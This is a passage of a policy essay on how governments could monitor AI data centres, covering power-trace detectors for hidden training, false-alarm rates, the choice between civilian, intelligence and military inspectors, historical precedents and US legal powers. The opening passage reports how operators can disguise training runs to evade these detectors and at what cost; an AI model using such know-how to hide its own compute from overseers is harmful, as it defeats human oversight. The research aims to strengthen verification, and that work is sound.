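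Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that measures a whole data centre's power use. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a chip's current during permitted work, then looked for anything that didn't match.

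| Experiment | Tested on | Result without disguise | Result when the operator disguises training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms | At least 87% of the hardest runs detected within a day |
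| Kimpson | One H200 chip | At least 99.9% detection | At least 99.9% against five disguises |

These are good results for such simple measurements. Disguise also reduced training speed by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, and the most effective disguises that Kimpson and colleagues found needed 93–267% more compute to train a small model equally well. But nobody in these experiments monitored a working AI data centre. Kimpson and colleagues used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and their disguises were not designed to defeat their particular detector. A government could reasonably pay for a trial at a real site based on these results, but should not yet write a law that depends on them.

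The devices also need protection and supervision. Rahman and Tajdari's method works against a dishonest data centre operator only if hardware on the chips prevents tampering with the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that external probes would probably need continuous on-site monitoring. Kimpson found that if the original recordings were unreliable, his detector could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. He recommends that the inspecting side witness those recordings and regularly test the detector with known training. The recordings should also cover several days. In an exploratory check, the detector used recordings from one day and wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days.

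Even a perfect detector of this kind would reveal little about the model. Training a medical model could look much the same on a power meter as training a prohibited one. To learn more, an inspector could repeat part of a declared training run on a separate cluster and check that the results match. Scher and Thiergart explain that this requires access to the developer's code, which may be among its most valuable secrets, and a cluster that both sides trust not to leak it. Rival states might take years to build such a cluster. A domestic regulator has an easier job, but it would still become an attractive target for foreign spies.

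None of this is military work, and a civilian agency could employ the engineers directly or contract them. Security agencies could help by trying to defeat the devices before anyone relies on them, a role Baker and colleagues suggest for intelligence agencies.

### What to do with an alarm

Suppose an agency screens 1,000 candidate sites, two of which contain hidden clusters. Its method detects 95% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 2% of the other sites. These figures are also illustrative.

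- True alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, or about 2.
- False alarms: 998 × 0.02 = 19.96, or about 20.

Only about one alarm in eleven is true, even though the method classifies 98% of the sites correctly. Hidden clusters are so rare that most alarms come from the small share of other sites that the method wrongly flags. If the agency sent armed officers to every flagged site, or cut off its power, about twenty of the twenty-two operators affected would have done nothing wrong. Some of them might be running services for banks or hospitals.

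A second check makes the remaining alarms much more reliable. If the agency examines the 22 flagged sites with another method that has the same error rates, about 1.8 true alarms and 0.4 false ones would remain, so roughly four in five would be true. This works only if the two methods make different mistakes. A factory that looks like a data centre in one infrared image will look like one in the next, but its electricity contract and chip purchases will probably show what it is. The agency can start with records, then ask the operator for an explanation, and inspect the site if the answer is unsatisfactory.

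Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse, because every new measurement is another chance of a false alarm. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At the same rate, separate detectors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute measurement, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. When Kimpson and colleagues instead combined evidence over many measurements, only three of 2,000 simulated honest sites set off an alarm in a day.

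Someone still has to decide how sensitive the detector should be. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator may accept more false alarms to catch every training run, while a cloud provider would rather not accuse its customers. A law should specify who makes this choice, require the agency to publish its error rates, and acknowledge that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. In the example, if the two detections are independent, the agency has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one of the hidden clusters. The chance of escaping detection also weakens any threat of punishment meant to deter their operators.

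The meaning of an alarm depends on the method. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did ordinary computing that wasn't on the list of permitted work, because it detects only whether work is undeclared. The site meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation responds to a rhythm that other machinery can also produce. Kimpson compares his alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an investigation but do not by themselves establish a violation.

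An operator might refuse to allow the next check. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that AI rules could make refusal itself a breach. An agency could then act on the refusal, which it can prove, without showing that the alarm was correct.

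## Choosing between a civilian agency, an intelligence agency and the armed forces

Monitoring AI data centres is mostly auditing, engineering and record-keeping, which a civilian agency can do with help from security bodies. Whichever agency is in charge will decide which companies to check, what counts as a violation and how much the public learns, so its other interests matter as much as its skills.

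The evidence favours putting a civilian agency in charge, with intelligence agencies supplying warnings and the armed forces defending sites in wartime. Congress made roughly this choice twice, for atomic energy in 1946 and for government computers in 1987. The United States is now moving away from this arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 gave the main decision about the most capable AI models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret systems.

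### How the bodies compare

The entries below are rough judgements, and a well-drafted law could improve most of them.

| | Civilian agency | Intelligence agency | Armed forces | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Measurement, auditing and standards, but often too few staff | Hacking, codes and foreign spies | Physical defence and logistics | Whatever it can recruit from member states |
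| Secret threat information | Through cleared staff and briefings | Collects it | Collects some and receives the rest | Only what states choose to share |
| Accountability | Congress, the courts and published rules | Mainly congressional committees that meet in secret | Congress and the chain of command | Its member states |
| Conflict of interest | May also promote the industry | Wants the models for its own work | Buys AI and leases land to data centres | Members may want each other's secrets |
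| Openness to challenge | Usually good | Poor when the evidence is secret | Depends on the procedure | Diplomatic complaints, rarely a court |
| Trust abroad | Moderate | Low | Low | Highest, if rival states join |

A civilian agency's main advantage is that people can contest its rules. It normally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and give reasons, and a company that dislikes the final rule can go to court.

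The closest thing the United States has to a civilian AI inspector is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the government's standards body. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often give it versions with reduced safety restrictions so that it can test what the models can do. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The need for secret information is therefore only a weak reason to replace civilians with an intelligence agency or the armed forces, since civilians can be briefed instead.

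The usual objection to civilian agencies is that they are too small. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who said that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. This is true, but money would fix much of it, and a new team at the NSA would cost money too. A less familiar objection is that CAISI has a conflict of interest of its own. It is the industry's main contact in the government and belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business, so it would have some reason to go easy on the American AI companies it inspected.

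The best argument for an intelligence agency is that it knows what foreign hackers are doing. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so its staff can judge from experience how dangerous a hacking tool is. They are also used to keeping secrets, which matters to a company that has to show them an unreleased model.

But an agency that exploits software flaws has its own uses for a model that finds them. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the NSA's deputy director wants "access to all the models", and that he linked this to acquiring and using AI faster as well as to testing it. The agency has already got around a Pentagon ban on Anthropic to use the company's Mythos model, according to a report quoted in RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China* (2026). *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital* (Grumaz, 2026) describes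 the agency's plan to revive Tailored Access Operations, its elite hacking unit, with a much larger budget.

The NSA may still judge models accurately, but a company cannot tell whether the officials asking for early access want to test its model, use it, or both. Kosiba said that human oversight would keep the agency's use of AI within the law. The NSA could also separate its testers from its hackers. However, it set out to merge its offensive and defensive operations in 2016, though RedState notes that it never fully did so. A company would therefore want the separation written into law.

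The armed forces are the obvious choice for air defence, and they can keep working in a war when a civilian inspector might have to leave. But few soldiers know how to audit a cloud provider's records. The Pentagon is also a large customer of AI companies. In spring 2026 it agreed to put seven companies' AI products on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute over limits on military use. If the Pentagon also inspected Anthropic's data centres, the company could reasonably fear that a harsh inspection was punishment for refusing its terms.

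A military body can still operate openly. The Army Corps of Engineers, whose staff are mostly civilians, decides whether landowners need a permit to fill in wetlands, and it publishes its rules. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that landowners could go to court to challenge the Corps' finding that their land contained protected waters. The procedures an agency must follow can matter more than the department it belongs to, although open procedures are easier to get from an agency that doesn't routinely handle secrets.

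### Public trust

Surveys are of limited help because few ask who should inspect AI companies. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much they trusted various organisations to develop AI. The armed forces did well, with 49% of people having at least a fair amount of confidence in them, about the same as for university researchers. But this result is old, and developing AI is a different job from inspecting it.

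AI researchers had a much lower opinion of the military. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 of them in 2019 and found little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, but a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations. The researchers' opinion matters in practice because monitors depend on staff who are willing to talk to them.

Trust abroad is lower. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that a median of 37% of people across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union. Pew asked about whole governments, so the survey doesn't show whether foreigners would prefer a civilian American inspector to a military one, though they probably would.

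### Atomic energy, 1945–46

The US Army built the atomic bomb, and in October 1945 the War Department had a bill ready to settle who would control the technology in peacetime. The May-Johnson bill, introduced by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, would have created a part-time commission of nine and a powerful full-time administrator. Serving officers could have held these posts. Breaking the bill's secrecy rules could have led to a long prison sentence.

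Supporters of the bill mostly argued that the Army already had experience running the factories and laboratories, and that a delay might scatter the staff. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the project's leading physicists, supported it at first. Many younger scientists did not, because they had worked under military secrecy during the war and thought secrecy would stifle research in peacetime. May's committee angered them further by holding only one day of hearings, and had to add another after they protested.

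Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that put five full-time civilians in charge, and President Truman came to support it. In February 1946, news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring interested in atomic research, and civilian control began to look careless. Senators saved the bill by adding a committee of officers to advise the civilian commission on military matters. The committee could appeal against the commission's decisions through the armed forces' civilian chiefs. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

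Civilian control did not prevent secrecy or conflicts of interest. The Act made nearly all information about atomic weapons and the production of their materials secret from the moment anyone created it, and the commission went on making bombs for the armed forces. The commission also both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress objected to the combination and split the agency up in 1974. A civilian AI agency would have a similar conflict if it had to monitor American companies and also help them beat China.

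The precedent is also less direct than it looks, because the government owned the atomic factories and the material inside them. Congress was choosing a manager for public property, whereas it would be choosing an outsider to inspect AI data centres, most of which belong to private companies. The argument about expertise still applies. The Army knew far more about atomic bombs in 1945 than any civilian agency did, yet Congress decided that the experts could move to a civilian employer or advise one.

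The scientists who campaigned against the May-Johnson bill founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which now works on AI. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), about strengthening the June 2026 order, objects to accepting AI systems' output on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that people can verify.

### Computer security, 1984–87

The dispute over computers in the 1980s is closer to the present one because it involved the same two agencies. On 17 September 1984, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive addressed a real problem, since foreign states, terrorists and criminals could intercept messages and break into computers, and scraps of unclassified information could reveal secrets when combined.

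The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government computer systems. He could review and approve all security standards, and examine government systems for weaknesses. The directive covered both classified information and sensitive unclassified information. Officials were to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies, but could not give them orders. Even so, the directive required a group of senior officials to identify types of private-sector information whose loss could harm national security.

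In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, widened the policy by issuing a second directive, which defined "sensitive" information to include economic, financial, agricultural and many other kinds of data. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards (as NIST was then called), told Congress that the definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on. His testimony appears in *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill that reversed the policy.

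Companies that sold information had the most to lose. Jack Simpson was the president of Mead Data Central, which ran Nexis, a database of news and other published material. He testified that control by the "Defense Community" threatened to bring the industry to a halt, and that unclassified information did not become more dangerous when someone typed it into a computer. According to later accounts, government officials also visited Mead and questioned it about its users. The fear of restrictions is well documented, but the committee's summary of Simpson's testimony mentions no such visits, so that story should be confirmed in the hearing transcripts before it is used as a precedent.

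The NSA's supporters had reasonable arguments. The government's computers were badly protected. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had examined 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. Donald Latham, the defence official who chaired the committee that set detailed policy under NSDD-145, pointed out that cabinet-level civilians supervised the whole arrangement. William Odom, the NSA's director, warned that a second security programme would duplicate his own. Even Kammer admitted that the NSA had skills that his bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

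Critics mostly accepted that the NSA was competent, but objected to how it would use its authority and how hard its decisions would be to reverse. Representative Jack Brooks complained that the agency had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Representative Dan Glickman noted that calling a regulation a national security directive could let officials avoid public notice and congressional oversight. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union said the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions.

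The White House withdrew Poindexter's directive in March 1987, and Congress passed the Computer Security Act later that year. Socolar (1987), in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, gave the General Accounting Office's support for the bill's purpose. The Act made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau only had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines where they suited civilian agencies. The NSA kept its role in classified systems and got at least one seat on a new advisory board. Agres (1988), in *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, reported that the information industry was relieved that the law had taken control of decisions about unclassified information away from the military.

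Papers that came out later reflect less well on the NSA. CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, a declassified memo that appears to concern an earlier version of the bill, describes the NSA's strategy as delay, in the hope that Congress would run out of time. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, by EPIC, a privacy group that campaigned on the issue, quotes a memo in which an assistant to the NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" NSDD-145, the directive that gave it more power. The NSA's concern for security may still have been sincere. But the directive looked like a president's response to a threat, and Congress would have benefited from knowing that the NSA had helped to arrange it.

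The Act did not settle the matter permanently. In 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would work together, which EPIC describes as an attempt to give the NSA back the authority that Congress had taken away. A civilian agency that depends on a security agency for expertise can lose control without any change in the law, so it needs enough technical staff of its own to know when to reject the security agency's advice.

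### The order of 2 June 2026

The order grew out of alarm over Mythos, which could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. It works in five steps.

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, which is a secret test of how good AI models are at hacking. The order leaves them to decide what counts as "advanced cyber capabilities".
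2. The same officials set a threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has crossed it and is therefore a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA's director and two White House officials.
3. A developer may ask whether the model it is working on qualifies. The government shares its assessments only "as appropriate", and has no deadline for replying.
4. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a model early.
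5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The last three steps are voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the order also rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The order applies to AI models and gives nobody the power to enter a data centre, count chips or demand electricity records. A company can train a model without telling the NSA, and the test covers only hacking. The order still sets a precedent for monitoring data centres, because an agency that already decides which models are dangerous is an obvious candidate to inspect the data centres where companies train them.

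Its most criticised feature is that developers cannot contest the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He adds that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark outsiders cannot see.

The label has no direct consequences under the order, and the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model unless its developer cooperated. But the label could have consequences elsewhere. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes in its WSGR Data Advisor that a covered model is a strong candidate for export controls, and that developers have little scope to challenge the decision when the record is secret and the standard undefined. Ropes & Gray expects that companies may come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps.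 A landowner can take the Army Corps of Engineers to court over how it labels a wetland, and it is hard to see why an AI developer should have less protection. The government could publish the threshold in general terms and let a different official hear appeals while keeping its test questions secret.

The administration's public reasons are mostly about speed. President Trump refused to sign an earlier version of the order, which asked for 90 days of access, because he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying their releases. These are good reasons to keep the process short, but neither explains why the NSA should decide on the label. The order's stated aim of protecting computer systems against foreign threats partly explains this, since the NSA knows a great deal about those threats, but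 the agency could have passed that knowledge to CAISI.

CAISI instead seems to have lost influence. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted the centre's work as national security concerns grew. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House to ask about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together. He also said that CAISI had helped American businesses by revealing serious security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so that they could avoid them. NIST has continued testing, and launched a new evaluation platform in July (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But if the reports are right, the White House could stop a civilian agency from publishing just by telling it to, so civilian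 status is a poor guarantee of openness unless a law requires publication.

The new testing framework is secret too. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Semafor's *View* presents both sides. Nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and secrecy makes it hard to believe that the government can evaluate AI models competently. But the framework may mainly give the government early notice of new hacking abilities, which it has reason to hide from foreign states. Both points are sound, but the second is a better reason to hide particular results than to hide the rules. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a September lawsuit against federal agencies, amid allegations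 that the administration could be using the framework to conceal corruption. The allegations are unproven, and a published framework would have made them easier to answer.

In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA had not said which companies were taking part in the programme. The programme is known to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion fits a protective purpose badly, because a developer cannot recall such a model once it is public. The reason may be practical, since the NSA can download these models itself after their release. Early access is most valuable for closed models, which are also the ones the agency most wants to use.

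According to ExecutiveGov, government access could mean using a model through the company's own service or running it on government machines. The second option usually requires a copy of the weights, which gives foreign spies another place to steal them from. A developer should therefore ask which kind of access the NSA wants before volunteering.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the NSA's new centre

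Trump gave intelligence officials a wider role when he put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The Force is hard to classify. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon under-secretary and the head of the government's personnel office. The defence secretary is a member. Trump promised that the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

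At its first meeting, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of AI models. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) also quotes Clayton as saying that the Force had set out how to put the companies' voluntary promises into practice. The Force is considering mandatory reporting, which under the reported charter could cover security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the Force has meanwhile told companies to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate a failure to take responsibility.

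Clayton once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and he has suggested its approach to risk and the Federal Reserve's as models for AI. Both are civilian bodies whose powers Congress wrote into law, which makes them interesting choices for an intelligence chief. Congress has not done the same for the Force, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorisation. Supporters could answer that a temporary task force exists to recommend laws, and that 120 days is a sensible limit. Its report is due around the start of February 2027 and should show whether Clayton wants an independent civilian regulator or a permanent role for the intelligence agencies.

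The NSA is planning a reorganisation before it is settled which kind of agency should monitor AI data centres. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported that the NSA would create five mission centres, including one for AI, starting in October. RedState says the new structure should be fully working by mid-January 2027. Grumaz notes that it was still unclear whether the centres would replace the NSA's existing departments or sit on top of them.

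An internal reorganisation cannot give the NSA new legal powers over companies, but it can influence which agency gets them, because governments tend to give new jobs to agencies that already have the staff. When the Force reports, the NSA should have a director and staff for AI, while CAISI may still be short of engineers and computers. If Congress wanted civilian control, it would probably have to fund a civilian agency's staff and computers before giving it the job.

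The Justice Department also set up its own task force on 5 November, in partnership with Clayton's, to protect American AI from foreign states, organised crime and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to check that they are keeping their promises, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Private auditors could do much of the routine checking, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has considerable influence over that auditor. A public agency would still need to set the auditors' standards and check some of their work.

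### An international inspectorate

No American agency, civilian or military, can reassure China about American data centres. An international inspectorate might, which is why several proposals borrow from the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. The United States proposed a similar body before the IAEA existed. In 1946, while Congress was debating the McMahon bill, it called for an international authority that would own or control dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, objecting to the inspections and to the United States keeping its bombs until the system was running.

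The IAEA opened in 1957 with a more modest task. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. These inspections rely on several assumptions, some of which fit AI poorly.

Nuclear inspection depends on having something to count. Inspectors weigh and measure uranium and plutonium, and treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. AI chips are just as countable, but copies of model weights are not. An inspectorate could therefore help to control large training runs, but would be much less useful after a model had spread.

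It also assumes that states consent, usually because they get something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive help with nuclear energy. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no duty to accept inspections, though all have volunteered some sites. AI inspections would have to cover the leading powers to serve most of their purpose, because the largest clusters are in the United States and China is the main US rival. The two governments have agreed that AI needs safety measures, according to iDNES.cz, but this is still far from agreeing to let each other's experts into data centres.

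Inspectors need a clear rule to apply. Nuclear inspectors have one, because diverting plutonium to a bomb is forbidden and everyone involved knows what that means. Governments have no comparable agreement on which AI training runs to prohibit, and the compute needed for a dangerous model will keep changing. An AI treaty could give the inspectorate authority to update a compute threshold, but states would then be agreeing to rules they hadn't seen.

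States must also believe that the inspectors are not spies. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports did lasting damage to the case for letting them in. The temptation to spy would be greater at an AI data centre, where a few files could be worth billions of dollars. An inspectorate would benefit from intelligence about undeclared sites, but it should not give intelligence agencies any information in return or employ people who still work for them.

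Finally, somebody has to act on what the inspectors find. The IAEA can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States and China each have a veto there and would probably block penalties against themselves. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. But the inspections gave other countries early warning, which may be the most an AI inspectorate could offer against a major power.

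These problems make an inspectorate a poor substitute for a domestic agency in the near future, but the choice of domestic agency will affect whether an inspectorate is possible later. The IAEA relies heavily on records that national authorities keep, and checks them against what it finds on site. If a civilian agency keeps the register of chips and large clusters, a government can show it to foreign inspectors fairly easily, whereas officials may have to declassify it first if the NSA keeps it.

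## Writing the powers to enter sites and demand information

A monitoring agency needs legal authority to obtain information that companies don't want to share. Governments have four main ways to enter a data centre or demand information about it. They can order a company to help with surveillance, order it to report, make checks a condition of an export licence, or own the land under the building. The United States has tried all four, but only the reporting order was designed for AI from the start. The table also includes a European and a Chinese legal power for comparison.

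| Power | What officials can get | Who approves it | How an operator can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| US compelled assistance (Section 702) | Help with collecting foreigners' communications | Two senior officials, under rules that a secret court approves each year | Petition the same court |
| US reporting order, 2023–25 | Reports on large clusters and training runs | The president, acting through the Department of Commerce | Refuse, and argue in court that the law did not allow the order |
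| US export licence conditions | Visits to check where chips are and who uses them | The Department of Commerce, with the host country's consent | Do without the chips |
| US military lease | Control of the land, plus whatever the lease adds | The armed service and its tenant | Negotiate, or build elsewhere |
| EU AI Act | Documents and access to the model | The European Commission | Challenge the decision in the EU's courts |
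| Chinese police inspection | Entry to machine rooms and copies of records | The police | Appeal afterwards, at least in principle |

### Ordering a company to help with surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of companies in the United States. Congress passed the Act in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the government had spied on Americans because of their political views, and added Section 702 in 2008.

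The procedure had three steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote rules for choosing targets and handling the information collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the rules for up to a year. The two officials could then send a directive to any "electronic communication service provider". The court did not approve individual targets, who numbered nearly 350,000 a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

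One directive listed in Georgetown Law's *Document Links* required a company to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the surveillance. "Facilities" could include rooms and equipment, so the power may extend to sites as well as records. But such a directive applies only to companies that fit the definition of a provider, and in 2022 one company persuaded the court that it did not.

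*Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, confirms the ruling without identifying the company. The government appealed and lost. The appeal judges noted that Congress could update the law to suit the modern internet, according to a case summary by Haska (2024). NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill* cites unnamed sources who say that the company provided a data centre service, which fell outside the definition because it did not itself let users send or receive messages. This is plausible, but the government has not confirmed it.

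Congress changed the definition in April 2024. The old catch-all covered any other communication service provider with access to communications. The new one, in the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States*, covers any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. A company no longer has to be in the communications business, or be able to read messages, to be covered. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, which the new wording could otherwise have covered. It also added "custodian" to the list of people the government can direct. The law firm ZwillGen had already warned that a similar proposal in the House would significantly expand the government's authority.

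At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Oracle probably fitted the old definition, which included companies that provide computer storage or processing to the public. Crusoe, a part-owner of the site, may not have, but it probably fits the new definition if its staff can reach the racks. The Justice Department said in 2024 that it would use the new wording only for the type of provider in the court case, but a later attorney general can drop that promise without asking Congress.

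Even so, Section 702 is a poor basis for monitoring AI. It exists to collect foreigners' communications, and officials may not use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States. It might cover a foreign customer's conversations with a chatbot, and perhaps the files that customer sends to rented chips. The government would have to interpret the law very broadly to use it for counting chips or reading an American developer's training logs.

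There is some reason to worry that such powers will be stretched. The 2024 law also added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and FBI analysts have improperly searched the collected data for information about Americans, including in connection with the 2020 racial justice protests, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Foreign intelligence need only be "a significant" purpose of the collection. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in March with two Republicans and another Democrat, would require it to be "the primary" purpose. This is a simple way to write a test for pretext into a statute, although someone would still have to determine the primary purpose.

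The bill would also repeal the 2024 definition and cancel every directive sent to a company covered only by that definition. A provider would have to give technical help only after the court had approved the specific method and sent the provider an order describing it. Officials would have to show that the help was necessary, narrowly tailored and not unduly burdensome to the provider or its other customers. A drafter could borrow these conditions for AI data centres, where a clumsy demand might interrupt work for thousands of customers.

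Most of the argument in Congress was about whether officials should need a warrant to search the data for an American's messages, as reformers wanted. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, testified that requiring a second permission to look at information the government already held would be a mistake in cases of terrorism or espionage. A compromise that passed the House in April would have required a lawyer's approval and a written justification for such searches, with up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse. These safeguards apply after a company has handed over the data, so they would not help a data centre operator that thinks the government should not have asked for it.

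Congress extended Section 702 twice in April 2026 while it argued over the programme. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known experience in national security, as acting director of national intelligence, and most Democrats refused to support another extension. The extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

The court had reportedly approved the programme for a year in March, and existing directives stay in force until they expire despite the lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Providers can still ask the court to set a directive aside, and the court can still hold them in contempt for ignoring one. In 2008 it ruled that it could enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law, even though that law had expired. Providers are also still protected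 from customer lawsuits, so complying is usually safer. Refusing can cost $250,000 a day, and the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). It is less clear whether officials could now send a first directive to a company that had none in June.

*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that collection under Section 702 can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Supporters regard this as a serious loss. KIOS reported in June that, according to the government, over 60% of the material in the president's daily briefing depends on Section 702.

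Congress had not renewed the law when Sledge wrote, but the administration was pressing it to do so before the new Democratic majority took over in January. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, signed a joint letter with the attorney general and the director of the CIA asking for renewal, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Representative Jim Himes, the incoming Democratic chair of the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted a quick renewal, while Wyden insisted on major reforms first. The annual defence bill, an obvious place to attach a renewal, was in danger of failing for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

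If Congress revives the old text unchanged, it will also restore the 2024 definition. Clayton would then help to authorise surveillance through data centres while leading the Super Intelligence Force. A company that received a demand from his office would have good reason to ask which of these two roles the demand related to.

### Ordering companies to report

The US government made its first general demand for information about AI clusters through a civilian department, using a law written for war. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

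The order set temporary thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster in one data centre, which is about 140 megawatts of older chips, as noted earlier. A run that mainly used biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. Commerce began collecting information in early 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on any relevant work they were doing or planned to begin within six months, and to answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days.

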